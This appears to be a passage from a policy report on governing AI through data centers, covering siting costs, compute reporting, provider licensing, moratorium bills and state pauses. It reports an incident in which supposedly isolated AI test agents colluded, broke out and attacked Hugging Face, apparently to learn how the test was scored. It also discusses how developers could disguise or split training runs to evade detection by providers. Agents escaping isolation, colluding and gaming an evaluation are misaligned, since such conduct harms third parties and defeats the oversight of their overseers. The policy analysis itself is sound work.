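| United Arab Emirates | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

A site in the Emirates would be worth about 3.5% more than an American one. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would drop from second place to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, India and Canada. A three-month delay would cost the owner $178 million, under 2% of the site's value. Doubling the price of electricity would cost an American site $441 million, and losing typical state tax breaks would cost it $338 million, both less than a year's delay. A government that wants to regulate data centers without driving away new ones should worry most about how long its approvals take.

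These estimates are for a site owner, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative. Scaled up to a gigawatt, the estimates put the cost of a year's delay at about $450 million a month. That is roughly half the invented value of $1 billion a month in the earlier examples, but it leaves out what a developer loses when its next model is late.

The ranking also does not account for war. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes structural damage, interrupted power and water damage from the fire suppression systems. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a short war would delay Emirati projects by six months and make them worth 1.7% less than American ones. A long war would delay them by a year and raise insurance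 and construction costs, which would widen the gap to 7.8% and drop the Emirates to sixth place.

Brookings lists three other risks for the United States. Spies or insiders could steal model weights or sabotage a site. The host government could use its own laws to demand data or change how the site operates. Finally, if much of American AI relied on foreign sites, the host countries could use them to pressure Washington in a dispute. Brookings has published only an outline of its project, which Google's charitable arm funds, and has not yet estimated how likely these risks are.

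The Carnegie paper, like Leicht, presents the same dependency as an advantage for the host, and argues that even a single-digit percentage of the world's AI computing would give a country or bloc this leverage. It favors democracies having that leverage, and warns against relying too much on the Gulf states because of their ties to China, their interest in surveillance and the volatility of their region. The Gulf also has less electricity to offer than its reputation suggests. Its six monarchies generated just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, less than a fifth of the American total.

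Both papers imply that the US government will care which country a developer expands into. A data center in Canada or Finland gives a US ally some leverage, and Iran is unlikely to bomb it. A safety regulator in one of those countries could probably impose modest duties on an American-run site without much resistance, but would have trouble enforcing anything the US government opposed.

### Data centers in orbit

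Several companies want to put data centers in orbit, where sunlight is almost constant and they don't need a county's approval to build. So far they have mostly plans and experiments. Starcloud, an American startup, launched a satellite with a single Nvidia H100 in November 2025, while the Colossus 2 data center has the computing capacity of nearly 1.5 million H100s. SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in January 2026 for permission to launch up to a million data center satellites, and Google plans to launch two test satellites by early 2027.

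Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, and this would apply to an orbital data center. Only a launching state can register a satellite, meaning a country that launches it, pays for the launch, or provides the territory or launch site. If SpaceX launched its own satellites from Florida, the United States would normally register them. A developer might try to register a satellite in a more lenient country by having a subsidiary there buy the launch, much as shipowners choose which country to register their ships in.

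A developer that put its chips on a satellite would still be subject to some American rules. It might not need an export license for the chips, because American export rules don't count a launch into space as an export. But a launch from Florida needs American approval, and even a satellite registered abroad needs the FCC's permission to serve customers in the United States.

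## Attaching AI safety duties to data centers

A government that inspects a data center can find out who is using a large amount of computing power and order the operator to cut that user off, but it can't tell from inspecting the building whether a model is dangerous. Rules for data centers are therefore more useful for enforcing safety requirements than for working out what those requirements should be.

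### The case for regulating compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, make the general argument. A developer needs data, algorithms, skilled people and compute, and they think compute is the easiest of these to govern:

- Compute is detectable, because frontier training needs data centers so large that they are hard to hide.
- It is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Nobody can do that with a published algorithm. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.
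- It is quantifiable. An official can count chips and look up their speed, but has no comparable measure of a researcher's talent.
- Its supply chain is concentrated, with one or a few companies at several of the steps.

Most industries face rules on the products they sell, but Sastry and colleagues argue that AI needs rules on production too. A single copy of a trained model may need only a few dozen chips to run, so a regulator would struggle to find every copy, especially after a theft. A training run on tens of thousands of chips is much easier to find. Some harms also don't depend on how widely people use a model. If one user gets a model to design a pathogen, the design can spread without any further use of the model.

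The researchers, several of whom worked at OpenAI at the time, disagree about which compute policies would be desirable, and they describe serious limits to what such policies can do. The algorithmic progress described earlier gradually puts older capabilities beyond a government's control. Some specialized models also need little compute to train. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. People can also make a model more dangerous after training. For example, researchers removed the safety features of a version of Meta's Llama 2 with one chip and $200.

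Other limits come from how companies and governments behave. Companies that lose access to chips will smuggle them, rent them abroad or help build a rival supply chain. Reports on computing use could expose trade secrets or personal data. A government that controls computing could use it to entrench itself, and powerful companies could capture the regulator.

Sastry and colleagues would apply controls only to industrial-scale computing, and only against harms so large that nobody could pay for them afterwards. Most computing would be unaffected, since AI chips for data centers made up less than 1% of the advanced chips produced in 2022. They also want regulators to review their thresholds at least once a year, which seems necessary because thresholds quickly become outdated. Colossus 2 would need just over two days, at about a third of its peak speed, to perform the 10²⁶ operations that trigger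 California's law.

### Four roles for compute providers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving safety duties to compute providers, the companies that make chips available to developers. A provider may run the data center itself, as Amazon does at New Carlisle, or only own the chips, as Oracle does at Abilene. Banks already have similar duties to identify customers, keep records and block illegal payments.

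| Role | A concrete duty | Could providers do it in 2024? |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect the machines that hold frontier model weights to a set security standard | Against opportunistic thieves, but not against persistent experts |
| Record keeper | Log how many chips each large customer used, and for how long | Yes, mostly from billing data |
| Verifier | Check a customer's reported training compute against the log | Probably, for very large training runs |
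| Enforcer | Refuse large amounts of compute to a customer without the required approval | Yes, by closing the customer's account |

Verification is the most technical of these roles. A provider can estimate how much computing a customer has used by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the rental time, and the share of peak speed that the chips typically reach. Suppose a customer rents 100,000 H100s for 60 days. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision often used for training. If they reach 34% of that speed, as Heim and colleagues assume in one example, the total is about 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations. The customer could have trained a model above the 10²⁶ threshold, but it could also have trained several smaller models or answered users' requests.

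To tell these apart, the provider can look at how the chips behave. In a large training run, tens of thousands of chips stay busy, exchange data in regular patterns and send little to the outside world. In research settings, software has sorted different kinds of AI work with 95% accuracy using measurements from the machines. Heim and colleagues warn that this accuracy may not hold in commercial data centers, and that even a 5% error rate could be too high.

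Because frontier training runs are rare, software that detects them can be fairly accurate and still produce mostly false reports. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are frontier training runs, and its software misclassifies 5% of each kind. It would flag 19 of the 20 training runs along with 49 other jobs, so 72% of the provider's reports to the regulator would be mistaken. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), nobody has systematically tested such software against customers who disguise their work.

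Heim and colleagues suggest asking large customers to declare what they are doing and then checking the declaration. This would probably work better than relying on the software alone, because a customer that disguised a training run would also have to lie about it, and a regulator could punish the lie.

A customer could still split a run among several providers so that none of them sees it cross the threshold. Heim and colleagues think this would be hard at the frontier, because each generation of models takes roughly ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is just above today's models, a developer would need more than ten providers to hide the next one. But two providers would be enough to hide a model at one and a half times the threshold.

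The scheme works best when the provider is independent of the developer, but often it isn't. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI train models on their own chips, and Amazon is both an investor in Anthropic and its supplier. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that such companies have strong incentives to collude on false reports. They suggest direct inspections, protection for whistleblowers and licenses that a provider could lose. These measures would need to be routine, since they would have to cover some of the largest sites in the world.

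A regulator would depend less on the provider if the chips recorded how many operations they performed. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that do this, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and a hostile owner could probably tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If chip companies started at the end of 2026, it would be widespread enough sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

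### What the United States tried

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required companies to tell the government about the existence, location and computing power of very large computing clusters (Federal Register, 2023). The initial threshold was a peak of 10²⁰ operations a second in a single data center with fast networking, or about 100,000 H100s. Colossus 2 had almost 15 times that much computing power in late November 2026. A developer that split its training among several smaller data centers might not have had to report any of them, though it would still have had to report a large enough model.

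The order also told the Commerce Department to propose rules for cloud companies, and it did so in January 2024. The rules would have required American providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and report any who might be training large AI models (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2024). They would also have let the Secretary of Commerce restrict customers from certain countries, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). Critics objected that identifying every foreign customer would invade privacy and put American cloud companies at a disadvantage. Heim and colleagues' proposal would have checked only the few customers using enough compute for frontier AI, but it would have included American ones.

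In September 2024 BIS, the agency that runs the export controls, proposed requiring companies to report every quarter on training runs and computing clusters above set thresholds, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies. By then the Commerce Department had already collected first responses to a similar mandatory survey from major developers and compute providers, Wilson Sonsini reports.

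President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. Two months later, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still described the cloud proposal as not enacted. The proposal also implemented a 2021 order on cyberattacks, as Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* notes, so it didn't depend entirely on the revoked order. Ansari argues that the 2023 order proved that reporting by cloud providers was workable. The survey supports this for clusters, since a company knows what it owns, but it is weak evidence that a provider could reliably spot a customer's training run.

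Federal policy then turned toward building data centers faster. In his last week in office, Biden ordered the Defense and Energy Departments to look for federal land they could lease for frontier AI data centers. The order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), defines these as sites that could develop, within a reasonable time, a model roughly equal to the best of the day in performance or computing used. Unlike a fixed number of operations, this definition doesn't go out of date, but it makes it harder for a company to know whether it is covered. The government could also have written safety conditions into the leases. In July 2025 Trump issued *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Executive Office of the President, 2025), an order to speed up federal permits.

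As of late 2026, the November export rule is probably the closest federal equivalent to these provider duties. An operator that wants advanced chips must know how much computing it provides to Chinese companies, which requires some of the same customer checks as the 2024 proposal. But the rule concerns the customer's nationality, not the safety of its models. California, New York and the EU have safety rules for models, but these place the main duties on developers. A data center in Texas can therefore rent chips to a developer without asking whether the developer has the safety framework that California requires.

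### A data center license compared with a safety case

Heim and colleagues raise the possibility of licensing compute providers, as governments license operators of critical infrastructure. Suppose the United States required a license for every data center large enough for frontier training, and allowed a developer to train a frontier model there only under a safety plan that a regulator had accepted. The arrangement would resemble the offshore regime described in the first section, with some important differences:

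| | Offshore platform | Data center |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the duty | The platform's operator | The site operator and chip owner for security, records and shutoff, the developer for the model |
| What the regulator approves | A safety case for one installation | The site's security and the developer's safety plan |
| What an inspector can see | The equipment that could cause an accident | Chips, power, network connections and logs, but not what a model can do |
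| What the regulator can stop | The platform, and most of the danger with it | A building or one customer's chips, but not copies of the model elsewhere |
| Who else is affected | Mainly companies that depend on the platform's oil and gas | Possibly thousands of unrelated customers |

No single company can be responsible for the whole site at Abilene, as an offshore operator can be for its plant. Oracle, which owns the chips, could promise to keep logs and guard the machines, but it couldn't promise that OpenAI's next model would be safe. To make that promise, it would need to inspect OpenAI's code and data, which providers generally don't do without a customer's permission. The developer therefore needs its own duty, and the license has to specify what each company is responsible for.

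The offshore timetable of six months' notice and reviews every five years is also a poor fit for AI training, because a developer might train several models in one building in a single year. If each month of delay costs $1 billion, the invented figure used earlier, a six-month wait before a training run would cost $6 billion. Leaving cost $10 billion in the first section's example, so it would take two such waits to drive the developer out. A regulator could avoid most of this cost by approving the developer's procedures once, requiring notice of each run and reopening the plan only when something important changed.

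An inspector on a platform can test a fire pump or look for corrosion. In a data center, an inspector could check the locks, count the chips and confirm which machines can reach the internet. An official examining the model needs access to the model itself, but can work from an office in another city. Confidential computing, a set of security features in some chips, could in future let developers prove some facts about their work, such as that they had run a particular safety test, while keeping their code and data secret. Heim and colleagues say that nobody has yet fully validated this in real operation.

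A data center provider can cut off one customer within minutes and leave the rest of the building running. This is an advantage for a regulator, who can stop an AI developer's work there without taking a hospital's records offline. But shutting down the wells on an oil or gas platform stops the main hazard, while a developer that loses its chips still has the model's weights and can continue from a checkpoint at another site, unless the regulator's order covers that site as well.

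In shared data centers, logs that help a regulator could also reveal the business of customers who have nothing to do with frontier AI. Foreign customers may worry most. Heim and colleagues point out that in 2022 the US government used surveillance powers to access more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts. If customers thought that a safety license gave the government another way to access their data, some would move to providers in other countries. Limiting the records to customers with enough chips for frontier training would address much of this concern.

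### What an inspector can't learn from the building

A gigawatt data center uses about the same amount of electricity whether the model it is training is dangerous or harmless. Power readings aren't even a reliable sign of AI, since climate simulations and other scientific computing can produce similar readings. Ansari found no published estimate of how often a system based on power readings would raise a false alarm.

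Counting chips can also miss dangerous models, because some may need very few chips. Models trained mainly on biological sequence data might help someone design a weapon, and the 2023 order set a much lower threshold for them, 10²³ operations. A company with 1,000 H100s running at 34% of peak speed would reach that threshold in less than four days, but a license requirement for gigawatt sites wouldn't apply to the company.

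The harm may also happen far from the data center. The offshore regime mainly protects workers, so the government that controls the platform also answers to many of the people at risk. Texas gets the jobs and tax revenue from a data center in Abilene, but if a model trained there helped someone attack a bank in Frankfurt, little of the harm would fall on Texans. The state therefore has a weak incentive to impose a strict license, even though it has power over the site.

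A site inspection might reveal little, as an incident in July 2026 shows. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. During the test, the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other and about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the test was scored. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company identified its agents as the likely attackers on July 20, a week after the attack ended.

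The incident damaged another company's systems, and inspectors at the data center would probably have seen only chips doing ordinary work. A provider might have noticed connections to Hugging Face, but developers use that site all the time. A license that applied only to training runs wouldn't have covered the incident either, because OpenAI was testing models that could already act as agents. Inspectors could have helped by checking whether the test machines were really cut off from the internet, but they would have needed to know that OpenAI was running a dangerous test and what precautions it had promised to take.

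### Making compute conditional on a safety plan

Defenders of site rules can reply that the site operator doesn't have to judge the model. An airline refuses to board a passenger without the right documents, and it doesn't have to decide whether that passenger is dangerous. In the same way, Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could withhold compute above a threshold until the developer shows that it has the required approvals. Applied to safety plans, this could work as follows:

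1. The developer gives a specialist regulator a plan for training, testing, securing and internally using its models.
2. The regulator accepts the plan or asks for changes.
3. Before supplying more than a set number of chips, the provider confirms that the regulator has accepted the plan.
4. The developer reports serious incidents and any important change to its methods.
5. If the developer breaks the plan, the regulator can suspend its acceptance, and the provider must cut off the chips.

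This would give safety rules a much stronger sanction than most have now. At $1 billion a month, a one-day loss of all compute would cost a developer about $33 million, more than 30 times California's maximum fine for a violation. The rule would also apply before a developer released a model, when the EU's main duties mostly don't. After an incident like the one at Hugging Face, the regulator could stop further tests until the developer showed that it had isolated the machines properly, and it wouldn't need to find the attack in the data center's power readings to do so.

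The regulator would still have to decide whether a plan was good enough, which is harder for AI than for an oil platform. Engineers have decades of experience with fires, leaks and structural failures offshore, but much less with AI agents. The Hugging Face attack happened during an evaluation, which any serious safety plan would include, so the regulator would have to treat such tests as hazards too. Otherwise, an accepted plan could give false assurance while the data center enforced poor precautions.

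Conditional access is also weaker where the developer owns the chips. Google, for example, wouldn't be a reliable judge of whether to cut off its own compute, so the regulator would need the power to inspect the site and order a shutdown. In the United States, this would probably require a new law, because the emergency powers behind the 2024 cloud proposal cover transactions with foreigners, and the Defense Production Act, which the 2023 order used to require reports on computing clusters, lets the government demand information. Heim and colleagues conclude that providers would need new legal authority to halt an American developer's training run.

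A country that adopted such a rule alone might lose customers to providers abroad. Heim and colleagues discuss a "club" in which the United States and its allies would sell advanced chips only to countries with similar oversight. This could leave customers with far fewer providers to switch to, but it might also hurt American chip companies and would work only while the members led in chipmaking. The United States could begin with its own sites, since it hosts most of the world's advanced AI computing. A single American state couldn't do the same, because developers could get compute from another state.

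A regulator that can cut off compute could also abuse that power. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests that a developer might have reason to fear losing its chips over a political dispute. Sastry and colleagues recommend legal limits on what regulators can control and what information they can demand, with public consultation and independent oversight. A licensing law could list the grounds for suspension and let the developer appeal quickly to a court, because a ruling that took months would come too late for a developer whose chips were off.

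## Refusing or delaying permission to build

A government can stop a data center most easily before it is built, and in 2026 many American states, counties and cities tried to. But the developer can also move most easily at that stage, because it has spent little on the site and can apply elsewhere. Most officials who refused or delayed projects were worried about electricity bills, water and noise, not dangerous models. The main exception is a bill in Congress that would halt construction nationwide until there are AI safety rules, and would ban exports of the hardware developers would need to build abroad.

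### What the moratorium bill would do

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214) on March 25, 2026. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced the House version (H.R. 9442) on June 24.

News reports often describe the bill as covering data centers above 20 megawatts, but that is only part of one of its two tests. A site counts as an AI data center if it meets either of these:

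- Its owner or customers use it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define.
- It has more than 20 MW of capacity, and its designers equipped it either to supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or to cool individual components with liquid.

A 15 MW site that trains AI models would therefore probably be covered, while a 30 MW site with ordinary air-cooled racks for email and payroll would not. Every frontier site easily meets both tests.

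The bill would ban building or upgrading AI data centers from the day it became law. Work would have to stop at unfinished sites, including any of the six Stargate sites under construction in April that were still incomplete. Existing sites could keep running. The bill doesn't define an upgrade, but its definition of a data center includes server racks, so replacing old racks with faster ones would probably be illegal, which would matter more each year as the hardware aged.

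The halt would end only when Congress had passed laws that expressly ended it and ensured that:

1. the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release, to make sure they are safe and don't threaten privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity";
2. workers share in the economic gains from AI, through policies that prevent job losses and spread the companies' wealth;
3. new or upgraded data centers don't raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, create union jobs, and need the approval of the communities they affect.

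Only the first condition concerns the safety of models. It would go much further than the laws in California, New York and the EU, none of which makes a developer wait for official approval before releasing a model. But, like the EU's act, it would mostly miss models that companies use only internally.

Taken literally, the third condition might be impossible to meet, since almost any large building does some harm to the environment. In practice, Congress would decide whether its own new laws were good enough. A later Congress could also repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions.

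The Secretary of Energy could enforce the halt with subpoenas and inspections, and could make future permits depend on compliance. The bill sets no fines. It requires quarterly reports on each site's water, energy, noise, wages and subsidies, but not on who uses the chips or what for. The inspections would therefore do little for the kind of compute oversight described in the previous section.

### A ban on taking the hardware abroad

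The bill also addresses the objection that AI companies would move abroad. It orders the Secretary of Commerce to ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for other large-scale AI training and use, to any country without laws comparable to those listed above. The hardware includes chips, networking equipment and storage equipment, and the ban also covers reexports and transfers within foreign countries.

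Probably no country would qualify at first. Even the EU has no such approval requirement, and it doesn't guarantee that local communities can veto data centers. An American developer that can now ship its chips to Canada without a license could not ship them anywhere for AI work. This would make L, the value of the access a company loses by leaving, very large in the first section's inequality, whichever country the company moved to.

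The ban covers only hardware, though, so a developer could still copy a model abroad and rent chips already there. The bill also doesn't specify how the ban would apply to chips made in Taiwan. The Commerce Department would probably have to rely on the existing rule for foreign goods made with American technology, and on the cooperation of allied governments. Those governments would have good reason to object, because they would lose access to chips for not having laws that the United States hadn't passed either.

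### The bill after the November elections

Neither version has advanced far. By the end of August, LegiScan's entry for the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* showed no action on the Senate bill beyond its referral to a committee. Siegel and Portuondo (2026), in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*, reported in July that the measures the House energy committee would soon vote on didn't include a moratorium.

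The November 3 elections improved the chances of a national moratorium on new data centers. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Two weeks later, leading House Democrats called for a moratorium (Times Republican, 2026, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*). Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the energy committee, had already backed one in June (Siegel, 2026, *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium*).

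The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in January, because unfinished bills expire with the old Congress. Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects a similar proposal but doubts anyone can yet tell how much support it will get (Edwards, 2026, *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*). President Trump opposes mandatory federal limits on AI and could veto the bill. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even a united Democratic party would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

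Republican Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri put "MORATORIUM on data centers" on a November 11 list of things his party should do before losing its majority, according to Townhall's *Republican Senator Josh Hawley Has Called for a Nationwide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). His terms differ from Sanders's, with his spokesperson saying the halt should last until Congress guarantees "no rate increases", according to a Washington Examiner article reproduced in VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley*. Hawley has also investigated OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, but he didn't make AI safety a condition for lifting the halt.

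Matt Hasan, an economist quoted in Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium* (2026), distinguishes politicians who want data centers to cover their own costs from those prepared to stop construction nationwide. The first group is much larger. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer has named electricity costs as a priority for 2027, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Giants Could Face A Regulatory Reckoning As US Democrats Take Congress*. Representative Lori Trahan plans a bill that would require independent experts to test leading models but would not halt construction.

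### The Texas pause

Texas has more large AI data centers than any other state, so a halt there affects frontier developers directly. In an August 3 letter to the state's electricity regulators, Governor Greg Abbott (2026) ordered an audit of every data center seeking a grid connection and said no more could go ahead until the audit was finished. Requests to connect to the main Texas grid had reached 474 gigawatts, over five times the grid's record demand, and about 90% of them came from data centers.

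The order applied only to a first group of 250 to 300 projects that ERCOT, the grid operator, was already planning to check (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). These projects had requested about 200 gigawatts, but ERCOT thought only 65 gigawatts of that was likely to be built by 2032 (Webb, 2026, *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans*). The main delay applied to users of at least 75 megawatts, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2026).

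Abbott's letter doesn't explicitly exempt sites that generate their own power, though in it he asks how much of its own electricity each project will provide. But a site that never connects to the grid doesn't need ERCOT's approval, so the August order couldn't stop it. On September 21 Abbott closed much of this gap by telling the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centers as well. A gas-powered site needs an air permit even without a grid connection.

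Environmental groups found that some construction permits were still going through at the agency, which then suspended them and shut down its automated filing system, according to HPPR's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). The groups also said that within days of the September order the agency had mailed preliminary approvals for three gas plants meant for data centers, according to Kern's *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze* (2026). Abbott's press secretary denied that the agency had approved any permits.

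On November 3 Abbott lost reelection to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had called his pause too weak. The agency resumed normal permit reviews on November 16, ending an eight-week freeze, although ERCOT wasn't due to report its findings until December 10. By its terms, the pause on grid connections was to continue until the audit was complete. The first data center permit after the freeze apparently went to SpaceX, for a $24 billion project at Starbase in south Texas, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

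A pause on approvals doesn't affect a site that already has them, and construction at Abilene continued throughout. Oracle said in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings there, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two came online around November 1.

Hinojosa takes office on January 19, 2027, and has promised to halt data center approvals until the legislature passes new laws, which could take until May. Zeitlin, in *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers*, cites figures from Modo Energy, a research firm, that show how much depends on the details:

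| Stage of the project in Texas | Capacity | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Under construction | 25 GW | 21% |
| Permitted | 4.6 GW | 4% |
| Announced, or with only a grid study submitted | 90 GW | 75% |

If she stops only projects without permits, the 29.6 gigawatts in the first two rows can go ahead. That is about as much as Epoch expected all American AI data centers to need in late 2027, so a halt of a few months might barely affect frontier developers. A halt that also covered sites under construction would affect them far more.

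### Other states and towns

New York may be the only other state with a statewide pause in force. *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*, a hostile opinion piece by Heffernan, reports that the state began a one-year pause on new hyperscale (very large) data centers in July. American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* says New York lawmakers were still considering a statewide ban in November. Both could be right if the governor imposed the pause and the ban is a separate bill.

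More states may halt construction. Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, said she would immediately sign an order pausing it, and Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, has called for a conditional moratorium. Cleanview, a data company, counts nine states whose governors have promised or imposed a pause, according to Heffernan. Those states have 158.6 gigawatts of planned data center capacity, 41% of the American total.

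Local governments have gone further than most states. In November, voters in 40 jurisdictions across ten states decided on data center restrictions and approved almost all of them, according to preliminary results reported in MeriTalk's *Chamber of Progress Urges Congress to Tighten Data Center Rules in 2027*. Harwood, North Dakota, was an exception. American Journal News reports that hundreds of municipalities have bans, but gives no source. On election night, Effingham County, Georgia, postponed a decision on a planned 3.2-gigawatt OpenAI site.

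A federal government that wants more data centers can work around some of these refusals. The Trump administration has promoted sites on federal land partly to bypass state and local opposition, and Democrats have introduced bills to stop this. In late November the Senate was considering a permitting bill that would make it easier for developers to sue the government if it denied them permits on environmental grounds, according to The Nation's *Voters Just Rejected Data Centers and Big Tech*, which opposes the bill.

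### What happens to a refused project

Refused projects are a useful test of how easily AI development can move before construction, when S, the investment a company would leave behind, is close to zero. A few cases suggest that developers often stay in the same area:

- In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, refused to annex the land for Project Blue, a large data center that would have used reclaimed city water. The developer kept the site, which was outside the city limits, and switched to a cooling system that needs much less water.
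- In October 2025 Microsoft gave up a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, and said it would look for another nearby. It was already building its Fairwater campus in Mount Pleasant, the next village, which approved more buildings there a few months later.
- In September 2025 Google withdrew a plan for a data center in Indianapolis shortly before the council was due to vote on it.

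The refusal in Tucson led to a different design and the one in Caledonia ended the project there, but neither did much to limit the company's total computing. These cases are well known and may not be typical. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted $18 billion of American projects blocked and $46 billion delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. These totals don't show how many of the developers built elsewhere.

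Many developers have a second site in mind before anyone refuses the first. A 2025 Texas law requires them to disclose duplicate requests for grid connections elsewhere in the state, which suggests that duplicates are common. The chairman of the state's utility regulator has said that much of the requested load won't come to Texas. Some of the projects that a moratorium appears to stop would therefore never have been built, and others have been proposed in several counties at once.

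Some developers respond to a refusal by changing the project. New Project Media's *Texas data center pause garners industry support, but brings out behind-the-meter bulls* reports that suppliers of on-site generation expected the Texas pause to increase their sales. The law firm Pillsbury advised that projects with their own power were better placed under the new policy. Kern gives the example of a power plant that Chevron is building for Microsoft with no grid connection. Utilities and power companies largely supported the pause, partly because the audit would remove speculative projects that were ahead of theirs in the queue.

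How much a host can demand before construction depends on the developer's next-best site. At an illustrative value of $1 billion a month, a refusal costs the developer $3 billion if that site would open three months later, and almost nothing if it would open at the same time. Hosts therefore have much more leverage if they refuse together. Even then, the states without promised pauses have about 228 gigawatts of planned capacity, judging by Cleanview's figures. If only a tenth of that is realistic, the remaining 23 gigawatts would still be within Epoch's range for what American AI will need in late 2027. Developers would lose some of their best sites and would probably have to pay more, but they could keep growing.

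Dan Ives, a financial analyst, expects that after the elections, 5% to 10% of planned American data centers will never open, according to Heffernan. Goldman Sachs expects the halts to be short.

### What hosts ask for instead of AI safety

A host government that refuses a data center gives up money. Kern reports that, according to Oracle's representatives, Abilene will collect about $30 million a year from the Stargate campus even after a tax abatement. That is about 0.1% of what the site cost, but around $230 a year for each city resident. The number of jobs is less certain. Oracle says there will be 1,000 long-term jobs, while the Texas Tribune reported that about 100 people are needed to run the campus.

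States also pay to attract data centers, mostly by exempting their equipment from sales tax. These exemptions are worth a lot because servers are expensive and need replacing often. At Texas's state rate of 6.25%, the tax on Abilene's roughly $21 billion of hardware would be $1.3 billion. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks subsidies, found in 2025 that at least ten states were each losing more than $100 million a year to such exemptions. Texas had raised its estimate of its 2025 loss from $130 million to $1 billion in less than two years.

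Virginia's legislative auditors estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment by companies using the state's exemption would have gone elsewhere without it. If that is even roughly right, companies can easily move a planned data center to another state before construction starts. The estimate is hard to check because companies have an obvious reason to say they need the exemption.

Fast approval may matter more than tax breaks. On the Carnegie study's figures for a 100 MW site, typical state tax breaks are worth about as much as avoiding seven and a half months of delay. A state without them could therefore compete by approving sites that much faster.

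A state could also promote AI safety by giving its exemption only to data centers that keep records of large customers and admit inspectors. If complying cost the site $5 million a year for twelve years, the total of $60 million would be less than a fifth of the exemption's value. Another state could offer the same exemption without the conditions, but six weeks' delay would cost the project about as much as complying, so the first state might still keep it.

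Politicians' requests suggest that they have other priorities. Newsweek also describes a statewide moratorium that Senator Raphael Warnock has proposed for Georgia. The table compares it with the others.

| Halt | What would end it | Does that include a rule for AI models? |
|---|---|---|
| S. 4214 | Federal laws on AI products, workers and data centers | Yes, approval before release |
| Hawley's call | A guarantee against higher electricity rates | No |
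| Abbott's pause in Texas | An audit covering power, water, tax breaks, ownership and effects on neighbors | No |
| Hinojosa's promise in Texas | State laws that protect electricity customers and give communities more control | No |
| Warnock's proposal for Georgia | Proof that a project won't raise bills, pollute or involve secret deals | No |

Elected officials have good reason to focus on these local effects. In an NBC exit poll in November, 76% of voters opposed new data centers in their own communities, and 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Some of these voters surely worry about AI itself, but a mayor can do something about noise and water, and would probably not know what to ask a developer about its models.

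Developers can also meet most of these demands fairly cheaply. The Chamber of Progress, a technology policy group, has proposed bills that would make large data centers pay the full cost of their electricity supply and disclose their water use. Paying more for electricity would probably cost developers less than a long delay. If developers accept such terms, much of the opposition may fade, and the hosts will have used their leverage without getting any AI safety rules.

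### Whether a halt would help

Ocasio-Cortez blames the lack of federal law for harms from AI, including surveillance and sexual deepfakes, and wants to stop data centers from expanding until Congress passes a law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Companies can currently keep building while Congress argues about AI. Her argument has some force because the bill would block construction until Congress acted, giving companies a strong reason to lobby for new laws. The offshore regime puts similar pressure on platform operators.

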